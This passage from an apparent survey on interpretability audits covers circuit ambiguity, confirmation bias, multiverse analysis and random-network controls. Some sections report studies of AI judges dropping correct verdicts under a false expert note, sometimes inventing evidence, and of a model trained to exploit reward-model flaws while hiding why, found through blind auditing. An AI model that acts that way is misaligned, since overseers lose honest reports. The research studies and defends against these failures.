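Dictionaries also apply their own cutoff before anyone prunes the graph. In a TopK dictionary, only the k latents with the highest scores are active at each token. Attribution graphs normally leave out inactive latents, so a latent just below the cutoff is missing even though a small change could activate it.

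Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 5, 3 and 2.9, so their activations are 5, 3 and 0. An auditor then makes a change earlier in the model that lowers the second score to 2.8. The third latent replaces the second in the top two, and the activations become 5, 0 and 2.9. The graph correctly predicts that the second score will fall by 0.2, but it wrongly predicts activations of 5, 2.8 and 0.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that such swaps are common. On five pairs of public dictionaries for small Pythia models, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the total squared change in activations.

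Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every latent's score and then selects the top k again. Li measures error as the size of the difference between the predicted and true changes, divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1. On one pair of dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121.

But the margin graph was worse at predicting what the model would do than the ordinary graph, and worse than simply predicting no change. Li put the predicted latent activations back into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 with the margin graph, 0.146 with the ordinary graph, and 0.237 when predicting no change.

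This result comes from the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. When one latent replaces another, the dictionary's reconstruction changes by more than the model's real activations do. In the model, the part the dictionary misses also changes, which cancels the excess. Li's test kept that part fixed, so the excess remained. The test covered one task and one pair of dictionaries, but it shows that a graph can describe the latents more accurately while describing the model less accurately.

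The cutoff also affects comparisons between dictionaries trained from different random seeds. Translating a graph from one dictionary to another loses much of it if the second graph includes only its own active latents. Adding the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of what was lost.

### Whether several circuits can be correct

Two different circuits for the same behavior may both be right. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary". They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet both got every test prompt right.

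After 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude from the search results that a task has no single mechanism. The accuracy of the shared edges shows, however, that the circuits had more in common than the overlap suggests, because overlap counts every edge equally, however much it contributes.

Three of the 11 edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. Deleting any one of the three from the full model barely changed its accuracy, but deleting any two cut it to about 31%. A method that tests edges one at a time could therefore discard all three. But when the researchers separated the prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three.

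Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, checked every subset of some small circuits. Yavuz was responding to a demonstration by the company Goodfire, where removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used three other models and questions that, like the riddle, require an intermediate answer (Simba, in the riddle). For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the intermediate answer. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

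A set of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preference in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference alone. So the 12 neurons can change the output, but they aren't the only set that can.

The best test of whether two circuits reflect different mechanisms is to run each circuit on the other's prompts. Makou and colleagues did this for a task in which Pythia models repeat a sequence of words. They found circuits separately for rarer and more common words. The circuits differed, but so did circuits from repeated searches with words of the same frequency. The average overlap between those repeats ranged from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. Edges that appeared only for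 words of one frequency helped with other words 81% to 97% as much as with the words they were found on. They conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished the two.

Other tasks give the opposite result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for one variant of a task often fail on another, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for each variant. A circuit's success on the other circuit's prompts is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism if both circuits contain parts that nearly every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP blocks, the large groups of neurons in each layer. An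 auditor should therefore also run the circuit on an unrelated task.

### Reading one published diagram

A published diagram usually shows less than the pruned graph. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning removes about nine tenths of the graph's parts, and the graph then explains 20% less of the model's behavior. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of parts and tens of thousands of edges, so they merge similar latents into boxes and draw a simplified version. Their graphs also don't show why the model's attention moved information from one word to another. A reader therefore can't conclude that the model ignored age because age is missing from such a diagram.

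The diagram may also have been selected from many. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They disclose this, and it's a sensible way to explore, but the selected examples don't show how often a graph is informative.

Readers need to know which connections the researchers kept when they tested a circuit. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of each part in the circuit, including connections that the diagram doesn't show. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

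The result also depends on the value that replaces a deleted part. In a second experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero, and a model's preference for the correct capital city fell by 27%. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But the preference barely changed when Yavuz instead replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so there was no sign that they held information about a particular city.

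If the behavior remained when the researchers kept only the edges in the diagram, those edges are enough to produce it on the tested prompts, but other edges might produce it too. In the loan example, the two debt edges might be enough for a refusal even if the age edges could also produce one. To find out whether they could, the auditor would have to remove the debt edges and see whether the model still refuses the applicant.

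## How auditors come to pick the explanations they expected

The loan auditor could defend treating the address as one feature or four, comparing against all applicants or only accepted ones, and setting the circuit threshold at 0.15 or 0.30. Nobody has time to run every combination, so the auditor has to decide when to stop. People tend to stop when a result makes sense to them, and an expected result usually does. An unexpected result looks like a mistake, so they check the code, try another baseline or draw a new sample. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports what one already believes, and it can distort an audit even when each step is reasonable.

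### Checking only the unwelcome results

Suppose the loan model does rely on age, but each specification has an independent 20% chance of wrongly showing that it doesn't. An auditor who runs one specification and reports the result is wrong 20% of the time. A colleague who expects the model to ignore age tries up to three specifications, stopping as soon as one gives the expected answer. The colleague wrongly clears the model if any of the three gives that answer, which happens about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

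The same habit works well when the expectation is right. If the model ignores age and each specification has a 20% chance of wrongly showing that it uses age, the colleague reports a problem only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time. An auditor whose expectations are usually right may therefore consider the habit good practice.

These figures assume that the specifications go wrong independently. Specifications that share a method or background data probably go wrong together, which would put the colleague's error rate between 20% and 49%.

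Rechecking a surprising result is fine as long as the auditor rechecks expected results just as often. Another remedy is to commit to a specification before seeing any results, which researchers call preregistration. Some people may also select explanations on purpose. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how an analyst can search among similarly accurate models for one whose SHAP values support a conclusion chosen in advance.

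### Chance findings among many latents

An auditor who tests many latents can find an expected result by chance. Suppose the lender's chatbot is sometimes rude, and the auditor tests 100 latents to see which are more active before rude replies than before polite ones. Suppose also that none of the 100 has anything to do with rudeness. A test with a 5% error rate will still flag about five of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is

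1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

or 99.4%. In a dictionary of two million irrelevant latents, the same test would flag about 100,000. If the tests are not independent, for instance because several latents respond to the same words, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but they tend to come in clusters.

Labels can make a false alarm persuasive. Suppose the five flagged latents are labeled "semicolons", "French place names", "ages and birthdays", "sports scores" and "cooking times". An auditor who suspects age discrimination will probably dismiss four of them as noise and report "ages and birthdays", although the test provides the same evidence for all five. Readers of the report can't tell that the auditor tested 99 other latents.

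A standard correction divides the error rate by the number of tests. With a limit of 0.05/100 = 0.0005 per latent, the chance of any false alarm drops to just under 5%, but the test also misses more real effects. The auditor could instead test the flagged latents again on new replies. An irrelevant latent has a 0.05² = 0.0025 chance of passing both tests, so the chance that at least one of the 100 passes both is 22%.

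Both remedies require auditors to count every latent they considered. That is hard when they scroll through a list of labels until one looks relevant, because this kind of search has no stated error rate to correct.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what signs. They rarely compared the scores, since 24 thought scores from different methods weren't comparable.

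One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan. A past bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The data scientist would have trusted the model's prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The first describes a more sensible model, but if the two differ only because of their methods or settings, that is no evidence that the model works that way.

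Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to choose between conflicting explanations. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions that defendants would reoffend. In 33% of cases, they chose a method for its theory or because it was more recent. In 32%, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. In another 23%, they chose LIME or SHAP because they considered them suitable for tables.

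Only the choices based on intuition clearly depended on what the explanation showed. One participant wrote that it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". Someone who prefers a method for its theory can choose it before seeing any results. This protects against confirmation bias as long as they stick with the method when they dislike the result.

Krishna and colleagues conclude that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no idea how to resolve disagreements. That figure comes from only the 14 people who said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The participants in both studies were data scientists, engineers and researchers. The studies did not test professional auditors, who may follow stricter procedures.

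### Lay users and wrong predictions

Larger experiments have used members of the public. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for 19 studies of 50 people each. On average, participants rated their experience with machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, but not the predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The methods GradCAM and BagNet highlight parts of the photograph, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of it to small patches of training photographs.

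| Method and photographs | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

In every study, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the participants had little reason to expect any particular bird. It may be closer to a general willingness to accept a computer's output. The studies also had no control group that saw predictions without explanations, because those people would have had nothing to judge by. The results therefore show that the explanations were poor at exposing errors, but not how much they added to people's trust.

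In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the classifier had identified the bird correctly, participants' success rates ranged from 33.8% with ProtoTree to 71.2% with GradCAM. When the classifier was wrong, they succeeded 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet.

Auditors can use the same comparison to check their own work. An auditor who finds the highlighted regions for "husky" convincing should also look at the regions for "wolf". If those look just as convincing, the appearance of the first explanation is no reason to believe the prediction.

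Seeing conflicting explanations doesn't reliably make people more careful. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked crowd workers to judge whether claims about COVID-19 and politics were true. One kind of explanation discussed a claim's wording, and another its social context, such as who had shared it. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who saw two explanations that agreed became more accurate, but people who saw two that conflicted did no better than people who saw none. When the explanations conflicted, some participants fell back on what they already believed, while others examined the explanations more closely and looked for further evidence. The participants were lay users, and they were judging claims rather than auditing a model.

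### Prior beliefs can change which method looks best

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logic. For example, people more often reject the argument "All birds are animals, no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" than the same argument about cats, although both are logically valid.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether belief bias affects comparisons between explanation methods. They used models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. One model was fairly accurate. Another followed the odd rule of selecting the first place in the passage where the question's last word appeared. A third was a smaller, moderately worse version of the accurate model.

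Crowd workers saw the ten words with the highest attributions from either integrated gradients or plain gradients, which use only the model's sensitivity at the input. In one experiment, 123 people predicted a model's answers. In another, 48 people saw explanations from two models and chose the model they thought would perform better.

| Task | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
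| Predict the accurate model's answers | 79% | 84% |
| Predict the odd model's answers | 69% | 58% |
| Choose the accurate model over the odd one | 89% | 95% |
| Choose the accurate model over the moderately worse one | 85% | 52% |

An evaluation that used only the accurate model, or compared it only with the odd one, would have favored integrated gradients. But in those tasks, people could do well by assuming that a good model answers as they would. The ranking reversed in the two tasks where this assumption helped less. Without explanations, people predicted only 16% of the odd model's answers and gave the true answer instead in 48% of cases, so they did use the explanations when they had them.

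Belief bias may not be the only cause of the result in the last row, since two reasonable models are harder to tell apart. Still, people using plain gradients told them apart 85% of the time. About half of the comments on integrated gradients in this task complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open whether integrated gradients was more faithful. If it was, an engineer might have made better use of it. They also point out that time pressure makes people rely more on prior beliefs and that crowd workers have a reason to hurry. Auditors often have deadlines too, but this study can't show whether they would make the same mistake.

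An auditor comparing explanation methods should include at least one model known to behave strangely, because a method that helps people only when the model behaves as they expect is of little use for finding faults.

### A false note can sway an AI auditor

AI agents now do some auditing work, and an agent's prompt often includes somebody's opinion about what it will find. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an opinion matters when the agent can check the facts itself. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B as judges. Each judge decided whether another agent had completed a task, such as fixing a bug or moving records between databases. The judges could read the full record of the agent's work, run code and inspect the resulting files.

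Each judge first assessed every case three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note in the prompt stating that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Across the four judges and five datasets, the false note overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 records had arrived in the new database but deferred to the supposed expert and failed the agent.

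A panel of three language models compared the judges' reasoning with and without the note. In 67% to 75% of the verdicts that the two Claude judges wrongly overturned, the judge had investigated properly and stated the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note. The other two judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

Telling a judge to investigate more may not help. The Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in cases where they took more steps. But the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23), and the extra steps may not have caused the errors, because difficult cases may both need more steps and have verdicts that are easier to overturn.

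The wording of the note mattered a lot. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, stating that the work had a fault influenced the judge much more than asking it to check for one. Confident notes had more influence than cautious ones, and notes from a "domain expert" had more than notes from another AI judge. Even when the writer admitted to having only skimmed the work, the note overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

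The best remedy was a single line of instructions warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for every requirement reduced it only to 16%. But the warning also made the judge less responsive to notes that were right, which corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts without the warning and only 12% with it. Brown and colleagues consider the reductions in overturned verdicts optimistic because they wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

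This experiment tested judges of completed tasks, not agents that interpret models. Such agents might be at least as easy to sway, because explanations are usually harder to verify than a count of database records. A sensible precaution is to leave the suspected answer out of the agent's prompt, or to run the agent both with and without it.

### Question wording

An auditor can also suggest an answer through the wording of a question. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) used one to study how Qwen3-8B responds when a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking.

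Jo first checked whether the oracle could identify an answer the model was already giving. The check used activations from 16 replies, recorded at the words where the model recommended walking, and varied only the question to the oracle.

| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

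An auditor who asked only the open question might have concluded that the activations contained no sign of the answer. Asking only the last question would create a different problem, because the oracle tends to choose one of the options it is offered. When Jo asked that question about unrelated texts on topics such as philosophy and cooking, 19 of the 23 clear answers were "drive". An answer of "drive" is therefore weak evidence about the model, while "walk" is more informative.

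Using this control, Jo looked at activations from just before the model stated its recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 replies, including 5 of the 6 in which the model then recommended driving. Jo takes this as preliminary evidence that the model leaned toward walking before it wrote an answer. The experiment covers one small model and one question, so the figures may not apply to other uses of such tools.

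Jo could reasonably reword the question until the oracle worked, because the model's actual answer was known and Jo had set a pass mark of roughly 10 out of 16 before comparing the wordings. An auditor who doesn't know the answer and keeps rewording the question until the oracle confirms a suspicion has no such protection. The options in the question also affect the answer. If the loan auditor asks whether the model refused an applicant because of age or debt, the oracle will probably name one of them, even if the real reason was the postcode. Each new wording needs its own test on cases with a known answer and on unrelated text.

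### Scoring agents against published explanations

One way to score an interpretability agent is to check whether it reproduces what human researchers have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the parts of circuits from six published analyses. The agent designed and ran experiments on each part and described the part's function, and GPT-5 matched these descriptions to the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, but so did a simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass.

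The scores turned out to be hard to interpret, partly because some published descriptions were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head, a part of the model that moves information between words, as a "previous-token" head. When Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 other texts, it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose points for disagreeing with the published label. The scores also did not depend on how an agent reached its answer, so a careful series of experiments earned no more than a good guess.

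The agent may not have needed experiments for some tasks. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the task with Mary and John, it listed individual parts and their roles from memory. It hadn't mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the task. For another task, about which object is in which box, it guessed a mechanism similar to the published one.

Researchers tested how much the agent depended on its experiments by mixing the results with randomly shuffled ones. The scores hardly changed until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's performance, though it may have helped when the results were only partly corrupted.

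Scoring an agent by its agreement with published answers rewards it for finding the expected explanation, which is a bad incentive for an auditor. Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If an agent claims that two attention heads do the same job, researchers can swap the heads' weights and see how much the model's output changes. By this measure, the human researchers' groupings were better than random ones on all five tasks tested, so the published work still has value. The agent's groupings usually scored between the two. The test only checks whether an agent groups the heads sensibly, not whether it describes their job correctly.

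### The dispute over chosen examples

Critics say that interpretability research as a whole mainly shows its successes. They argue that prominent papers offer striking, hand-picked examples instead of setting a practical task in advance and comparing the new method with existing ones. Readers then can't tell how often the method fails, and policymakers may conclude that researchers already understand how models work. The critics generally accept that such examples are useful to science, but they object to treating them as evidence that a method is reliable.

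The usual reply is that examples are a legitimate source of hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its method uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so it doesn't directly require the text to be true.

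The researchers used the method to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The generated texts suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Anyone with access to the data could confirm this without trusting the generated texts, so the researchers' selection of the case doesn't undermine this finding.

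Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the texts often contain false details. One about Korean historical records, for example, named a source that the original passage didn't mention. They advise people to read for general themes and to trust claims more when they recur over several tokens. Thematic and recurring claims were more often true in their tests, but the tests covered only claims about the input, which a reader can check, not claims about the model's reasoning. Reading for themes also makes confirmation bias more likely, because a broad theme such as "concern about the user" fits many more cases than a specific claim.

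### Blind audits

A stronger reply to the critics is that people have used these methods to find faults they hadn't known about. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, AI systems that grade a model's answers during training. The model had learned of 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and it exploited them without admitting why.

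Three of the four teams found the objective, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. The teams didn't know the objective beforehand, and the organizers, who did, graded their answers against it, so the teams couldn't simply confirm what they expected.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors and looked through the active latents until it found one related to flaws in reward models. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data, using the same sentence, found the relevant documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems that misbehave, so the team's success was not good evidence that latents had revealed what the model was hiding.

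In another test, latents did add information. While the model was adding chocolate to a recipe, some of the active latents were about flaws in reward models, and switching these on and off showed that they contributed to this behavior. Searching the training data using the recipe as the query would have returned only more recipes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents. Agents that could read the generated texts identified the cause of its behavior more often than the comparison agents, and they could succeed without the training data. The experiment answers part of the criticism because the researchers fixed the task in advance and compared their method with others.

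Anthropic advises against strong conclusions from four teams and one model, and notes that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault. The teams also knew something was wrong with the model, so they had good reason to keep searching until they found it. Neither the exercise nor AuditBench, where every target has a hidden behavior, can show how often auditors would accuse a harmless model. Such mistakes do happen. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a harmless model's probe scores looked suspiciously high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not with a larger, more varied set.

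## Testing whether a finding survives other reasonable choices

Auditors can accuse a harmless model as well as clear a harmful one. The best protection against both mistakes is to decide what would count as evidence before seeing any results. A careful test has seven steps:

1. Write down the claim and what would refute it.
2. List the defensible specifications.
3. Measure the noise floor of each method.
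4. Run every specification on the list.
5. Run the same specifications on controls with a known answer.
6. Check the claim on fresh data, or by changing the model's input directly.
7. Report everything, including the runs that failed.

Statisticians call the comparison of many specifications a multiverse analysis. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that shows why such comparisons are useful. Independent analysts reanalyzed the data behind 100 published social science findings. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite effect.

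### The claim and the list

"The model relies on age" is too vague to refute, so our loan auditor instead claims that, for refused applicants, age is among the three features with the largest average attributions, ignoring signs. This claim fails if any specification on the list ranks age fourth or lower and the gap between age and the third-ranked feature exceeds the noise floor.

This time the loan model is a neural network. The auditor can compare refused applicants with a background dataset of approved applicants or with a single baseline, either the average applicant or a row of zeros. Age can be in years or in ten-year bins, and the explanation method can be Shapley values or integrated gradients. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications, and the auditor needs a reason to include each one. The row of zeros is unrealistic, but it is a common default, so a lender could easily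 have used it.

Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, report some consensus that every specification should be justifiable. A stricter rule is that the differences between specifications should be arbitrary, with no reason to prefer one to another. The choices of age coding and method may nearly meet this rule. The choice of comparison group does not, because changing it changes the question. The auditor should therefore treat the list as three sets of four specifications, one set for each comparison group.

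To preregister the test, the auditor gives the claim and the list of specifications to someone outside the audit before running anything. Others can then see whether the auditor later adds or drops a specification. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends preregistration because choosing the "important" specifications gives researchers another way to influence the result. Preregistration doesn't help if the auditor slanted the list from the start, perhaps after trying out the model, so the auditor could also let someone who expects the opposite result add to it. *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026) offers practical guidance on preregistration and on judging whether specifications are defensible and equivalent.

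### Why "7 of 12" is a poor summary

The table shows whether age was in the top three.

| Compared with | Shapley, years | Shapley, bins | Integrated gradients, years | Integrated gradients, bins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 4 |
| Average applicant | yes | no | yes | no | 2 of 4 |
| Row of zeros | yes | no | no | no | 1 of 4 |

The claim as written has failed. If the auditor reports that age was in the top three in 7 of 12 specifications, readers will probably think there is a 58% chance that age matters. The specifications are not a random sample, and they all use the same model and dataset, so the fraction can't be read that way.

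The count also depends on which baselines are on the list, even though the model stays the same. Without the row of zeros, the count would be 6 of 8, or 75%. With a second unrealistic baseline that gave the same results as the zeros, it would be 8 of 16, or 50%.

"Age matters relative to approved applicants" is a better summary because it includes the comparison being made, and all four specifications that make this comparison agree. It means age is one of the main features separating the scores of refused applicants from those of approved ones. The weaker results in the other two rows don't contradict it, because approved applicants may be much younger than refused ones, with the average applicant's age in between. The auditor should still publish all three rows.

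Rewolinski and colleagues look for the choice that matters most by comparing specifications that differ in only one. In the table, changing the coding of age changes the answer in 3 of 6 pairs, and changing the method does so in 1 of 6. Changing the comparison changes the answer in 3 of 4 sets, although each set has three specifications and so has more chances to show a difference than a pair. Changing the coding makes no difference when the comparison is with approved applicants.

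A common alternative is to train a model to predict the results from the choices and then see which choices it relies on. Rewolinski and colleagues found that such models often fit the results poorly. Their method can also look for the worst case, which helps find a choice that is usually harmless but changes the result drastically in a few combinations with other choices.

### What statisticians disagree about

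Rohrer and colleagues distinguish between using a multiverse analysis to criticize a published result, to persuade readers that a conclusion is solid, and to find out what is true. Gelman, who helped introduce the method in 2016, saw it mainly as a tool for criticism. A critic only needs to show that the researchers could plausibly have reached a different answer.

Testing a finding under many specifications persuades only readers who accept the list of specifications. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski ran many specifications on three datasets about teenagers and concluded that digital technology use has only a small association with well-being. Twenge and colleagues doubted some of the choices, ran their own list on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

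The third purpose is the most disputed. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe an analysis in which Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications, counted the statistically significant results and their directions, and concluded that findings in political science are fragile. Auspurg objected that many specifications were unjustified, for example because they violated the statistical method's assumptions. The results became more stable after she removed most of the unjustified ones. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that their method lets researchers see which assumptions matter most, which is a more modest use than counting results.

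Linde, Sun and Chan want readers to interpret each result together with the choices that produced it, as in the three rows of the loan table. Rohrer and colleagues attribute a more cautious reading to Hall and colleagues, in which every result of a justified specification is treated as possible, however rare it is. They admit that this is unattractive to authors who want a clear conclusion. The cautious reading suits an audit better, since a regulator may want to know about any reasonable comparison in which age counts.

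Grouping the specifications by question avoids averaging across different questions, which critics could say leaves all of them unanswered. The list of specifications still depends on someone's judgment, and nothing fully removes that problem, but publishing the list with reasons lets critics rerun the analysis without the entries they reject.

Running many specifications can also be expensive, because each added choice between two options doubles their number and some explanations of large models need a lot of computing. *Making Uncertainty Visible* recommends a small, preregistered selection of the most important specifications. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about her paper with Rohrer and Gelman, Jessica Hullman (2026) notes that an AI agent can now build an analysis of many specifications from a published paper with almost no effort. Running the specifications is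 therefore becoming easier in many fields, but someone still has to decide which ones belong together. Hullman warns against using many runs to put off that decision.

### Random networks as a control

Since all 12 specifications share a model and a dataset, they could all be wrong in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a control for this. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some spots seemed to respond to the photographs.

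The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, since its methods often find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers can test for this by giving the network new random weights B times and applying the same method each time. If k of the random networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

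If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A p below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

Probes for sentiment in film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT. But their results did not differ significantly at any layer from results on 100 randomly reinitialized versions of the network. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the results differed significantly only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because a word often reveals its own part of speech, and this information survives a pass through random layers. Comparing with random networks therefore measures what training added to the information already in the input.

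Researchers can also randomize only part of a network. To test probes that predict the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M, researchers kept the model's embeddings, the learned vectors that represent words at the input, and randomized the layers after them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's last layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so the trained layers had added information about geography.

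A test that randomizes all the weights can still leave some false findings of this kind, because with a 5% error rate it can pass up to one random network in twenty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore goes too far in claiming that none can remain.

The control also has to fit the claim. Suppose the loan model receives age as a number from 18 to 90 and most other features as numbers from 0 to 1. Age may then get a large attribution even in a random network, because it varies more. If age is in the top three in 60 of 100 random networks, its rank in the real model is poor evidence that the model learned from the loan data to treat age as important. The real model's output may still depend on age, whether or not training caused this.

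### Explanations as statistical estimates

The paper's broader proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like an opinion poll's estimate of a party's support. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, the answer e gives to q)

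where D measures how far apart two answers are. The best explanation has the lowest error, but several may tie. More data and better estimates of uncertainty can't break such a tie.

In the paper's small example, an input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit keeps some of the parts and sets the others to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output for both inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}.

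Changing A and B separately shows which candidate circuit is correct. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1. The circuit {B} ignores A and predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish the candidates.

The paper therefore recommends that researchers report the remaining error, its uncertainty, and all the explanations that fit equally well. They should also test their claim against suitable controls and say whether it is descriptive, predictive or causal. These recommendations don't apply to exploratory work that only looks for hypotheses. Researchers can still choose questions that favor their explanation, but readers can then see that they did. The extra work is moderate, since some controls need no retraining and at most one run of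 the model.

### Planted effects and fresh data

Researchers can use a random network to check whether a method finds things that aren't there, and a positive control to check whether it misses things that are. Sarpong and Commey describe a positive control for text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, who add telltale words to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether an attribution method ranks those words near the top.

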